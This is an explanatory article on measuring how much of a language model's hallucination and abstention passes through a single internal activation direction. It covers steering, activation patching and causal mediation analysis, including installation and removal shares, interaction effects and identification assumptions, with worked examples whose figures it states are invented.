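# Measuring how much of a language model's hallucination and abstention runs through a single internal direction

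## Hallucination, abstention and the idea of a single controlling direction

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. When a user asks it for a fact it never learned, it often produces a fluent, specific and false answer. This is commonly called hallucination. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, prefers "confabulation", because "hallucination" implies a false perception, whereas the model is piecing together a plausible answer from patterns. A confabulation is a confident, substantive and wrong answer to a question the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

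When a language model lacks an answer, it sometimes confabulates and sometimes abstains, for example by saying "I don't know." Since 2024, several research groups have looked inside models for what determines which of these happens. They have found directions, lines through the space of a model's internal activity, that separate the questions a model can answer from those it cannot. Researchers can change the model's behavior by pushing its activity along some of these directions. Measuring how much of the model's ordinary behavior depends on any one direction is a separate and harder problem.

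### One question, three outcomes

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, to name the sport Michael Batkin plays. When they gave the model an unfinished sentence about Batkin, it continued with pickleball and a short description of the game. When they put the question in the usual chat format, it apologized and replied that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. The first output is a confabulation and the second an abstention. The third possible outcome is a correct answer, which the model readily gives for Michael Jordan. For Batkin, a correct answer would require either knowledge or a lucky guess.

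Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, count a reply as abstention if it gives no substantive answer because it expresses uncertainty, claims inability, declines, or rejects the person or premise in the question. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models abstain when they should, has similar grading instructions, which count pointing out a flaw in the question as abstention but not a direct answer without caveats. Declining a harmful request is a different behavior, but Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, group harmful requests with ambiguous questions and missing knowledge under "abstention". Results about abstention in different papers may therefore concern different behaviors.

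Kazei tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 784 questions. The model answered 30.0% correctly, abstained on 18.8% and got 51.3% wrong. Some of the questions concerned obscure facts that the training data probably contained, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. The model got about two thirds of these wrong and abstained on none of them. It abstained only on questions about events after its training data ended.

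Larger models recall far more facts, but recalling facts and abstaining when they lack the answer are different skills. On the leaderboard for *AA-Omniscience*, Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models hallucinate because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, much as some exams do.

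### From the question to a number

These models are transformers, a kind of network that first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position, the model keeps a list of numbers, a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model used in many of these studies, has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers per position. Components called attention heads carry information between positions, while others called MLPs work within a position.

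Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, traced how Gemma recalls facts about people, films, songs and cities. Early attention heads gather the pieces of a name into its last token. Later heads move the relevant attribute from there to the end of the prompt, where the model computes a score for every possible next token. These heads can retrieve a sport for "Michael Jordan" but not for "Michael Batkin", so the reply about Batkin opens with either an apology or a guess. The opening mostly determines whether the full reply abstains or answers. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, compared the scores of the best answering token and the best abstaining token before the model had produced a word. The higher of the two matched the behavior of the full reply 97.6% of the time.

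To see what a direction is, shrink the residual stream to two numbers. Suppose that at the last token of the name the vector is (4, 1) for Jordan and (3, 8) for Batkin. Let the candidate direction, the line whose role a researcher wants to test, be v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The projection of a vector onto v says how far the vector lies along that line. To get it, multiply matching entries and add:

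- Jordan: 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.2
- Batkin: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 8 = 8.2

The projection onto v is low for the familiar name, Jordan, and high for the unfamiliar one, Batkin. Adding 5 × v to Jordan's vector gives (7, 5), which has the same projection as Batkin's vector, 8.2. The result still differs from Batkin's vector because its component at right angles to v comes from Jordan's. In Gemma, that component covers 2,303 of the 2,304 dimensions.

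Researchers have several ways of finding a candidate direction. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation to predict, for example, whether the model will abstain. The weights define a direction. A cruder method, the difference of means, averages the activations separately for questions the model can and cannot answer, then subtracts one average from the other. Itai and colleagues did this with 64 pairs of questions that differ only in one slot of a shared template, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, an invented novel. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. Ferrando and colleagues found latents that respond to familiar or to unfamiliar names.

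These methods can give different directions. Computed from only the two toy vectors, the difference of means is (−1, 7), which lies along a line 45 degrees from v.

Steering and activation patching change the activations instead of reading them. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream while the model runs. For example, adding 20 × v to Jordan's vector gives (16, 17), with a projection of 23.2, nearly three times Batkin's. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another to see how the output changes. For example, an activation from the Batkin question can be copied into the run on the Jordan question.

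### Why one direction would matter

If a single number controlled whether a model abstains, a developer could read that number before the model produced its first word, and raise it when the model was about to guess. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) popularized the phrase "mediated by a single direction" for this kind of idea in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which studied refusals of harmful requests.

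Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, describe the doubt that a model expresses in its answers as controlled by a single direction. They steered the model along this direction so that the doubt in its words better matched how uncertain it was about the meaning of its answer. On Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over three sets of trivia questions, confident hallucinations fell from 32.4% of replies to 22.3%. Correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%, and abstentions rose from 19.1% to 27.9%.

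An engineer who can steer the model's behavior with the direction may not mind how much of the original behavior runs through it. The share matters more for monitoring and explanation. If only a fifth of the difference between answering and abstaining runs through the direction, a monitor that tracks it could miss many errors, and it would be mostly false to explain a given error by saying that the model confabulated because its value along the direction was too low.

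### The default "can't answer" mechanism

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic have made the most detailed proposal for how a model comes to abstain. They built a simplified model to stand in for Claude 3.5 Haiku, using about 30 million features, units that often correspond to a recognizable concept. They then graphed which features influence which others on a particular prompt, and tested the graphs by strengthening or weakening groups of features in the original model.

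On the Batkin question, sports-related features promote naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. The chat format itself partly drives this group, because features that respond to almost any exchange between a human and an assistant activate it, making abstention the default. A set of "unknown name" features, which also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, further promotes abstention.

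Jordan's name, by contrast, activates features specific to him. These activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, so the model answers "basketball". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, describes the same circuit as being on by default and turning off when the model recognizes what the question is about.

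If the account is right, forcing the brake off should make the model confabulate, and it does. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess. Inhibiting those features on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball".

It also explains a naturally occurring error. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. It abstained when asked the same question about Josh Batson, an author of the study whose name is less familiar. On the Karpathy question, several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. This activity was enough to suppress the default abstention even though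 the model lacked the fact. The model eventually abstained when the researchers inhibited these features substantially.

This account is uncertain because the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. In one test, activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model abstain on the Jordan question. More generally, the interventions had to be very strong compared with the features' ordinary activity, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they have found "only a part of the story". The proposal also doesn't require a single direction, since it describes groups of features that activate and suppress one another. Many inputs converge on the "can't answer" group, which makes a bottleneck plausible, but whether that bottleneck is a single direction has to be measured.

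Nguyen and colleagues offer a different account, based on ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They found that the attention heads and MLPs that matter for the choice between answering and abstaining were typically 5% of the total, spread over many layers. Components that promote answering tend to act early, while those that promote abstention act later and are often too weak to reverse the earlier effect. In this account, a model confabulates because a correct signal to abstain comes late, whereas in Anthropic's account the signal is on from the start and is wrongly switched off. Both accounts may be right, since they concern different models and different kinds of questions. Many of the questions in Nguyen and colleagues' tests had no answer or came with a passage that lacked it. But if later layers still affect the choice, a direction read at one early layer would capture little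 of it.

At the end of the network, a single direction always determines the model's preference between any two tokens. The model scores each token by taking the dot product of the last residual vector and that token's own vector, so the preference depends only on the residual vector's projection onto the difference between the two tokens' vectors. This follows from the arithmetic and doesn't explain why the model abstained. A single direction is a discovery only if it appears earlier in the network and applies to many different questions.

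### Tracking, controlling and using

Papers on these directions make three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the direction tracks knowledge, so the projection onto it differs reliably between questions the model can answer and questions it cannot. The second is that the direction controls behavior, so pushing the model's activations along it makes the model abstain or confabulate. The third is that the model uses the direction even when nobody edits its activations.

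A probe can easily read information along a direction that the model makes little use of, so tracking does not imply control. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) computed a difference-of-means direction between questions about real and invented entities in Gemma 2 2B. The direction separated the two kinds perfectly. Yet adding it to the residual stream made the model abstain less and fabricate more, the opposite of what should happen if the direction controlled how the model responds to fake entities. The direction they used to produce abstention was nearly orthogonal to it.

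Being able to control a behavior through a direction also doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), adding one shared direction raised abstention on answerable questions to between 78% and 100%, while a random direction of the same size never raised it above 13%, so the effect is not just a result of disturbing the network. But adding a direction can move the projection to values that no ordinary question produces, like the 23.2 in the toy example, and Che and Li point out that a large enough edit may recruit pathways that the model does not ordinarily rely on. They also distinguish between two claims about use, that the direction's natural value is enough to produce the behavior and that the behavior depends on that value.

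Of tracking, steering and use, only use needs to be measured as a fraction. Tracking is measured by the classifier's accuracy. The effect of steering depends on the size of the push, so there is no fixed total to divide it by. For use, the total is the gap in the model's ordinary behavior between questions it can answer and matched questions it cannot. In Che and Li's test of Llama 3.1 8B on 400 matched pairs, abstention was 44.75 percentage points more common for the unknown entities. Some of that difference may arise through the candidate direction, and the rest arises through a bypass, meaning some other route through the network.

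## What "the fraction explained" means

Splitting a gap like Che and Li's 44.75 points between a direction and its bypass requires two abstention rates that ordinary use of a model never produces. One is the rate on known questions when the projection has the value it takes on their unknown partners. The other is the rate on unknown questions when the projection has the value it takes on their known partners. Causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that turns these rates into a fraction, comes from epidemiology and the social sciences. A typical question there, mentioned in *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* (Rijnhart, Lamp and colleagues, 2021), is whether smoking affects insulin levels through body mass index.

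### Four runs of the model

In mediation analysis terms, the question is the treatment, the projection is the mediator, and the model's behavior is the outcome. In each matched pair, X = 0 is the known question and X = 1 is the unknown one. Z0 and Z1 are the projections these two questions naturally produce. The outcome Y is 1 if the model abstains and 0 if it doesn't, so its average over many pairs is an abstention rate.

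Y(0, Z1) then means the abstention rate on known questions that carry the projections of their unknown partners. There are four such combinations. The rates in this table are invented:

| Question | Projection taken from | Symbol | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Known (unedited) | Y(0, Z0) | 20% |
| Known | Unknown (installation) | Y(0, Z1) | 30% |
| Unknown | Known (removal) | Y(1, Z0) | 45% |
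| Unknown | Unknown (unedited) | Y(1, Z1) | 70% |

The earlier toy example was an installation, because adding 5 × v to Michael Jordan's vector gave it Michael Batkin's projection. Removal subtracts 5 × v, or (3, 4), from Batkin's vector, (3, 8). The result, (0, 4), has Jordan's projection, 3.2, and differs from Batkin's vector only along v. In general, the edit adds or subtracts (Z1 − Z0) × v, so its size differs from pair to pair. The later layers then run as usual.

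The two middle rows are harder for epidemiologists to measure. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that even a randomized crossover trial, which gives each participant both treatments in turn, can't separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. According to Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, researchers then didn't study these effects for nine years because they believed the effects had no empirical content. With a neural network, a researcher can rerun the same question with only the projection changed, and so can measure all four rates.

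### Splitting the total effect

The total effect is the difference between the two unedited rates:

Y(1, Z1) − Y(0, Z0) = 70 − 20 = 50 points.

Now change one thing at a time, starting from the known question. Changing only the projection gives the pure indirect effect:

Y(0, Z1) − Y(0, Z0) = 30 − 20 = 10 points.

Changing everything except the projection gives the pure direct effect, which is what the bypass does alone:

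Y(1, Z0) − Y(0, Z0) = 45 − 20 = 25 points.

These add up to 35 points, not 50. The missing 15 points appear only when the projection and the rest of the model change together, and they make up the interaction:

Y(1, Z1) − Y(0, Z1) − Y(1, Z0) + Y(0, Z0) = 70 − 30 − 45 + 20 = 15 points.

The total effect equals the pure indirect effect plus the pure direct effect plus the interaction. This holds for any four numbers and needs no assumption about how the network works, because the interaction is defined as the total effect minus the other two terms.

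The interaction can be read as the difference between two effects of the same change. Moving the projection from Z0 to Z1 raises abstention by 10 points on a known question and by 25 points on an unknown one. This could happen if a recalled answer competes with the push to abstain on the known question, while little competes with it on the unknown one.

Removal starts from the unknown question, so it takes away the 10 points that the projection supplies alone and also the 15 that it supplies jointly with everything else. Abstention falls by 70 − 45 = 25 points. Dividing by the total effect of 50 gives:

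- installation share: 10 / 50 = 0.20
- removal share: 25 / 50 = 0.50
- interaction: 15 / 50 = 0.30, the gap between the two shares

The remaining half of the total effect is the pure direct effect, whose share of the total always equals 1 minus the removal share.

One share can be 0 while the other is 1. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, give the example of clownfish, which are all born male. In a group of males, one changes sex, and the group can then have offspring. Here the group of males is the cause, the female is the mediator and the offspring are the outcome. The whole effect is interaction between the males and the female. A female without males has no offspring, so the installation share is 0, and males without a female have none either, so the removal share is 1.

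The reverse can also happen. Suppose a model abstains exactly when the projection or a backup signal is high, and both are high only on unknown questions. Installing the projection alone produces the full effect, so the installation share is 1. Removing it changes nothing because the backup signal is still high, so the removal share is 0 and the interaction is −1. Someone who ran only one of the two edits would conclude that the direction explains all of the effect or none of it, depending on which edit they ran.

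### One name for two quantities

Many papers report a "natural indirect effect", but the term can mean either of the two effects, so readers need to check which one is meant. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) introduced the word "natural" and defined the natural indirect effect with the treatment held at its reference value while the mediator changes. This is the installation effect, 10 points in the example. The statistician Tyler VanderWeele, following Robins and Greenland, calls this the pure indirect effect. His natural indirect effect instead holds the treatment at its new value, which gives the removal effect, 25 points.

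The term "natural indirect effect" has been used for two different quantities. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) credits Robins and Greenland with the terms "pure direct effect" and "total indirect effect", and Pearl with renaming the same quantities. But the natural indirect effect in that chapter includes the interaction, unlike Pearl's. Pearl objected to including it in a 2014 article. Including it makes the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, but only if the direct effect is measured for the change from the old treatment to the new one and the indirect effect for the reverse change.

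Research on language models uses both meanings. In *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of two models that are responsible for toxic replies. Their natural indirect effect is an installation effect, because it keeps the original question and changes the internal activation. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) explain in a footnote to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that they use VanderWeele's convention, so theirs is a removal effect. Given the same model, direction and questions, the two groups could report natural indirect effects of 10 and 25 points and both be correct. Rijnhart and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by using the labels "pure natural indirect effect" and "total natural indirect effect".

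In activation patching, researchers usually call one prompt clean and the other corrupted. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define denoising as running the model on the corrupted prompt with an activation from the clean one, and noising as the opposite. They treat the clean prompt as the treatment and the corrupted prompt as the baseline, so when the unknown question is the treatment, installation is denoising and removal is noising.

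A researcher might naturally label the known question "clean" because the model answers it correctly, and would then describe installation as noising. Taking the unknown question as the baseline also changes the interaction share from 0.30 to −0.30, because the total effect becomes −50 points while the interaction stays at +15. It is therefore safer to name an edit by stating which question the model reads and which question supplies the projection.

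### Choosing what to report

Pearl's 2014 article describes the installation effect as the sufficient part of mediation and the removal effect as the necessary part. In his example, a training program raises students' exam pass rate from 24% to 70%, partly by getting them to do more homework. If students did the extra homework without the program, the pass rate would rise by only 3.5 points, about 8% of the total increase. If they took the program but did no extra homework, it would rise by 32 points instead of 46, about 30% less. The 8% is more relevant to a school that wants to replace the program with cheap encouragement to do homework, while the 30% is more relevant to a school that plans to run the program but can't get students to do the homework.

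The same choice arises for a direction, and it corresponds to Che and Li's distinction between a natural value that is enough to produce a behavior and one that the behavior depends on. The claim that a model abstained because its projection was high implies that it would have answered if the projection had been at the level of a known question, so the relevant evidence is removal. If the concern is instead that raising the projection will make a model abstain on questions it can answer, the relevant evidence is installation.

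The removal edit also deliberately creates the kind of mismatch seen in Claude 3.5 Haiku's error about Andrej Karpathy's paper, where a question about something unfamiliar to the model produced an internal signal more typical of something familiar.

Averaging the two shares gives 0.35, which divides the interaction equally between the direction and the bypass. Neither edit produces this value, and reporting only the average hides the range from 0.20 to 0.50. A paper that gives all four rates lets readers calculate whichever share they need. Researchers in other fields often leave out the interaction; most of the 174 epidemiological studies that Rijnhart and colleagues reviewed did not assess whether the treatment and the mediator interact.

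Another approach is to set the projection to the same constant for every question, for example zero, and measure how much of the gap between known and unknown questions remains. The remaining gap, which statisticians call the controlled direct effect, depends on the constant. Suppose every known question in the example has a projection of 3.2 and every unknown one 8.2. Fixing the projection at 3.2 leaves a gap of 45 − 20 = 25 points, whereas fixing it at 8.2 leaves 70 − 30 = 40. If the projection is fixed at a value that neither kind of question produces, the four rates don't determine the gap.

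Pearl's 2001 paper describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because it is measured with aspirin at the untreated level, which is none, and the drug does nothing without aspirin. The controlled direct effect is not zero if a doctor gives the patient aspirin with or without the drug, because the drug then works. The indirect effect has no controlled version, because holding a mediator constant can't remove the direct path.

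VanderWeele's four-way decomposition, which Ikram and VanderWeele explain, builds on the controlled effect. It divides the pure direct effect into a part that remains when the mediator is absent and a part that comes from the mediator's ordinary baseline level. This division makes sense when the mediator is reversible tissue damage, which a patient may not have. But a projection has no obvious value that means "absent", and the version of the decomposition in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* leaves the choice of reference level arbitrary. The three-way split avoids this choice because it uses only values that the questions produce.

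### The same edit, measured on confabulation

Abstention and confabulation are not opposites, since a model that doesn't abstain may also be right. Suppose that the model in the example answers 70% of known questions correctly and 10% wrongly, with the other 20% being abstentions. On unknown questions it guesses correctly 2% of the time, gives a wrong answer 28% of the time and abstains on the remaining 70%. Wrong answers are therefore 18 points more common on unknown questions. (Strictly, a wrong answer to a known question is not a confabulation, so the outcome that both sides share is a wrong answer.)

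Installation raises abstention on known questions by 10 points. Suppose that 9 of those points come from correct answers and 1 from wrong answers, which fall from 10% to 9%. The total effect on wrong answers (the confabulation effect) is an increase of 18 points, so installation's share of it is −1/18, or about −0.06, compared with 0.20 for the abstention effect.

That could suggest that the direction has almost no bearing on confabulation. Removal shows otherwise. It lowers abstention on unknown questions by 25 points, so the model now attempts an answer in those cases, and it lacks the facts. If 1 of the 25 points turns out to be correct and 24 wrong, the results are as follows:

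| | Abstains | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, unedited | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Known, after installation | 30% | 61% | 9% |
| Unknown, after removal | 45% | 3% | 52% |
| Unknown, unedited | 70% | 2% | 28% |
| Total effect, in points | +50 | −68 | +18 |
| Installation share | 0.20 | 0.13 | −0.06 |
| Removal share | 0.50 | 0.01 | −1.33 |

Without the unknown question's projection, wrong answers on unknown questions nearly double, from 28% to 52%, so the direction strongly reduces confabulation. When the model lacks a fact, any answer it attempts is likely to be wrong, which raises confabulation. Lacking the fact also raises the projection, which lowers confabulation by making the model abstain more. The 18 points are the net result of these two opposing effects.

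For a user, the rate of wrong answers over all questions is more useful than the rate over attempted questions. On unknown questions, the edit hardly changes the rate over attempted questions, which goes from 93% (28 of 30) to 95% (52 of 55). These percentages leave out the main result, that the model attempts many more questions. They also describe different sets of questions, because the edit changes which ones the model attempts.

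### Averages, variation and individual replies

A removal share of 0.50 means that half of an average difference disappears. It does not measure how much of the variation between questions the projection explains.

Suppose a test set has equal numbers of known and unknown questions, and the model abstains on 45% of them overall. The variance of abstention, scored 0 or 1, is then 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. The abstention rate for each kind of question differs from the overall rate by 0.25, so the difference between the two kinds accounts for 0.25² = 0.0625 of that variance, or about 25%. If the projection takes one value on all the known questions and another on all the unknown ones, it explains the same 25% whether its removal share is 0, 0.50 or 1. The percentage measures how well the projection sorts questions, and it would be the same if the projection had no effect on the rest of the network.

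In this case the projection would be the same for all unknown questions, so it also could not distinguish those on which the model abstains from those on which it confabulates. A direction can carry half of the average effect without helping a monitor predict which unknown questions the model will get wrong.

The installation share doesn't show how many individual replies the edit changes. If abstention on known questions rises from 20% to 30%, 10 questions in every 100 may have switched from an answer to an abstention, or 25 may have switched to an abstention while 15 switched the other way. The installation share is 0.20 in both cases, but the edit changes 10 replies in the first and 40 in the second. A researcher can tell them apart by comparing the replies to each question before and after the edit.

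The removal share also differs from the fraction of abstentions that removal eliminates. On 100 unknown questions, removal reduces the model's abstentions from 70 to 45, a net drop of 25, or 36%. The removal share is 0.50 because it divides that 25 by 50, which is the 70 abstentions minus the 20 that the model makes per 100 known questions.

### When the ratio breaks down

The fraction of an effect that passes through a mediator is usually called the proportion mediated, although it can be less than 0 or greater than 1. In the confabulation example, the pure direct effect is 52 − 10 = 42 points, or 2.33 times the total effect of 18.

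Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, ran into this problem when planning a study of AI agents that carry out tasks in a sequence of steps. Mahale planned to rank the steps by the share of their influence on the final decision that passes through later steps. In one constructed case, a step had a direct effect of −0.10 and an indirect effect of +0.40, for a total effect of +0.30. The ratio of its indirect to its total effect is 4/3. A step that works only through later steps scores exactly 1, so it would rank below the first step, whose direct effect partly cancels its indirect effect.

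Mahale preregistered this ranking before noticing the flaw, and credits earlier work on mediation with identifying it. The amended rule leaves the share undefined if the direct and total effects have opposite signs, the direct effect is larger than the total, or the total is close to zero. Mahale also requires a count of the excluded cases. Replacing 4/3 with 1 would be worse, because it would make two opposing effects look like complete mediation. Similarly, the R package *manymome* computes the proportion mediated only if all the effects have the same sign.

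Checking the sign of the pure direct effect won't catch every problem. In the confabulation example, the direct and total effects are both positive, but the direct effect is larger than the total, and the installation and removal effects are both negative. The changes in points (−1 when the projection is installed, +24 when it is removed) are easier to interpret than the shares.

The share is also unreliable when its denominator is small. Suppose a model abstains on 20% of known questions and 22% of unknown ones, and installation adds 1 point. The share is 0.50. With 400 known questions and 400 unrelated unknown ones, the standard error of the 2-point gap is about 2.9 points. A second sample could easily give a gap of 0.5 or −1 points, and the same 1-point installation effect would then produce a share of 2 or −1. *Statistical properties of four effect-size measures for mediation models*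 notes that the proportion mediated needs large samples, large effects or both to give unbiased estimates, yet is the measure researchers report most often.

For the same reason, the researcher should divide the average effect of the edit by the average total effect, which keeps every matched pair. If the model abstains on both questions in a pair, or on neither, the total effect for that pair is zero and its share is undefined. Averaging the individual ratios would require dropping such pairs, so the result would describe only pairs selected for having a difference.

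### Probabilities and logits

The shares also depend on the scale used to measure the outcome. Researchers often measure a model's preference in logits instead of rates. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). It is zero at 50%, and it stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 1% to 2% is a bigger step in logits than going from 50% to 60%.

In logits, the four abstention rates in the example are −1.39, −0.85, −0.20 and 0.85. Using these values, the installation share rises from 0.20 to 0.24, the removal share falls from 0.50 to 0.47, and the interaction falls from 0.30 to 0.23. These changes are small only because all four rates are far from 0% and 100%.

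If the projection and the bypass each add exactly 2 logits in favor of abstaining, without affecting each other, both shares are 0.50 and the interaction is zero on the logit scale. If such a model starts at −3 logits, the abstention rate is 5% on known questions, 27% with either change alone and 73% with both. Measured in rates, the installation share is 0.32 and the removal share is 0.68, so the interaction is about 0.35. If the model starts at −1 logits instead, the rates are 27%, 73% and 95%, the two shares swap values, and the interaction is about −0.35. The mechanism is the same in both cases, and both interactions arise only because the curve that converts logits into probabilities is steep in the middle and flat at the ends.

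This is a special case of a result that Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove. The interaction is zero if the effects of the mediator and the bypass on the outcome add up, and effects that add up on one scale generally don't on another. A paper that reports an interaction therefore needs to state the scale. The average logit over many prompts is also not the logit of the average rate, so a share computed from token scores can't be converted into a share of behavior using the averages alone.

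Logits are useful for studying mechanisms because they register influences too weak to change the reply. That sensitivity is a weakness when measuring how much ordinary behavior runs through a direction. For example, an edit that moves a model from −6 to −3 logits closes half the distance to zero but raises the probability of abstaining only from 0.2% to 4.7%, so a user would see the same reply almost every time.

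## The assumptions behind the fraction, and which of them a network satisfies

In studies of people, nobody can observe the two mixed outcomes, Y(0, Z1) and Y(1, Z0), so researchers infer them from other data under strong assumptions. With a network, researchers can compute much of what they would otherwise have to infer by rerunning it. But they can't show by rerunning it that two questions differ only in whether the model knows the answer, or that an edited activation resembles one that occurs in ordinary use.

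### The standard conditions

Suppose researchers study whether smoking (X) affects insulin levels (Y) through body weight (Z). Let C be all the relevant variables they measured before anyone started smoking, such as age. Y(x, z) is the outcome a person would have with treatment x and mediator value z, Zx is the mediator value they would have under treatment x, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". The table gives an invented example of how each condition could fail.

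| Condition | In symbols | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| No unmeasured confounding of treatment and outcome | Y(x, z) ⊥ X given C | Stress makes people smoke and also raises insulin |
| No unmeasured confounding of treatment and mediator | Zx ⊥ X given C | People take up smoking because they are already heavy |
| No unmeasured confounding of mediator and outcome | Y(x, z) ⊥ Z given X and C | Among smokers, a gene raises both weight and insulin |
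| No mediator-outcome confounder affected by the treatment | Y(x, z) ⊥ Zx′ given C, even if x′ differs from x | Smoking reduces exercise, which affects both weight and insulin |
| Consistency | If X = x and Z = z, then Y = Y(x, z) | Weight lost through illness affects insulin differently from weight lost through dieting |
| Positivity | P(X = x given C) > 0, and P(Z = z given X = x, C) > 0 for every z that occurs under the other treatment | No smoker is as light as the lightest non-smokers |

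*BayesGmed*, a paper on software for mediation analysis, lists the first four conditions in this form. *Mediation Analysis With Intermediate Confounding* explains that epidemiologists also assume one person's treatment and mediator don't affect another person's outcome. This assumption can fail for vaccines, but it holds for a model with fixed weights because separate runs don't influence one another.

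If all the conditions hold, the "mediation formula" gives the average of the unobserved outcome:

E[Y(1, Z0)] = Σc Σz E[Y | X = 1, Z = z, C = c] × P(Z = z | X = 0, C = c) × P(C = c)

The formula takes the average outcome of treated people at each mediator level and weights it by how common that level is among similar untreated people.

The formula can reproduce the removal rate in the earlier invented example, where the model abstains on 70% of unknown questions. Here we leave out C and assume the projection is either low or high. Among unknown questions, 60% have a high projection. The model abstains on 90% of these and 40% of the rest, which makes 70% overall. Only 10% of known questions have a high projection. The formula then gives 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 90% = 45% for Y(1, Z0), without anyone editing the model.

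### Sequential ignorability and the cross-world problem

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, condense the confounding conditions into two statements, which they call sequential ignorability:

- {Y(x′, z), Zx} ⊥ X given C
- Y(x′, z) ⊥ Zx given X = x and C

The treatment must be as good as random among people with the same C, and the mediator must be as good as random among people with the same C and the same treatment. Randomizing the treatment guarantees only the first condition.

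Their example is an experiment in which 136 students watched one of two newscasts, identical except for the last story, about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One version presented the rally as a free speech issue and the other as a threat to public order. The experimenters wanted to know whether the framing changed students' tolerance of the Klan by changing how much they cared about public order. They could randomly assign the newscast but not the students' concern for order, and political ideology could affect both that concern and tolerance of the Klan.

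Researchers can adjust for a confounder such as ideology by measuring it before the treatment, but this doesn't work for a confounder that the treatment changes. *Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?* examines how much of the benefit of bystander CPR comes from restarting the patient's circulation before hospital. The first recorded heart rhythm is a problem because ambulance crews record it after compressions have begun, and the compressions may have altered it.

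Even without such a confounder, Y(1, Z0) combines the treated and untreated worlds. It is the outcome for a patient who receives the treatment but has the mediator value they would have had without it. Once a doctor treats the patient, nobody can observe Z0, so nobody knows which value to set. One experiment can show how common each mediator value is without treatment, and another can set treatment and mediator together, but neither shows which patients would have had which value without treatment. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, combining the two experiments still requires cross-world independence, the fourth condition in the table.

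Andrews and Didelez (2020) show in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* that this independence can fail even when every other condition holds. They imagine a gene that slows the walking of people with a bad knee. After knee replacement, the gene no longer slows walking but causes scarring, which lowers quality of life. The gene affects walking speed only without surgery and affects quality of life directly only with surgery, so it doesn't confound the two within either world. But it still links a patient's walking speed without surgery to the same patient's quality of life with surgery.

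In their simulations of this case with a yes-or-no outcome, the mediation formula's direct effect was off by up to about 4 percentage points under realistic settings. For one of these settings, they also calculated that, without assuming cross-world independence, the data are compatible with any direct effect between −42 and +57 points.

### Rerunning a network

Checking cross-world independence would require a "crossover trial without carryover effects", a phrase Andrews and Didelez attribute to Robins and Greenland. The experimenter would observe a person under one condition, return everything to its starting state, and observe the same person under the other. This is possible with a network that has fixed weights and no memory between runs. The experimenter can also set the network's mediator directly, which an ordinary crossover trial does not allow.

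For each matched pair, the reply after the removal edit is the cross-world outcome Y(1, Z0). If the model samples its replies at random, the researcher averages over several replies. The researcher doesn't need an independence assumption, because they know which value belongs to which question.

Setting the projection also removes mediator-outcome confounding. Suppose an early signal of familiarity lowers the projection and separately makes the model more likely to answer. In unedited runs, a low projection would correlate with answering even if the later layers ignored the projection. When the researcher sets the projection to a new value, the familiarity signal keeps its old value, so any change in the reply comes from the edit.

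The question determines the familiarity signal, so the signal is a confounder affected by the treatment, the kind that blocks this analysis in people. Such signals are probably everywhere in a transformer, but they don't bias the rerun. Any effect they have that doesn't pass through the projection counts as part of the bypass.

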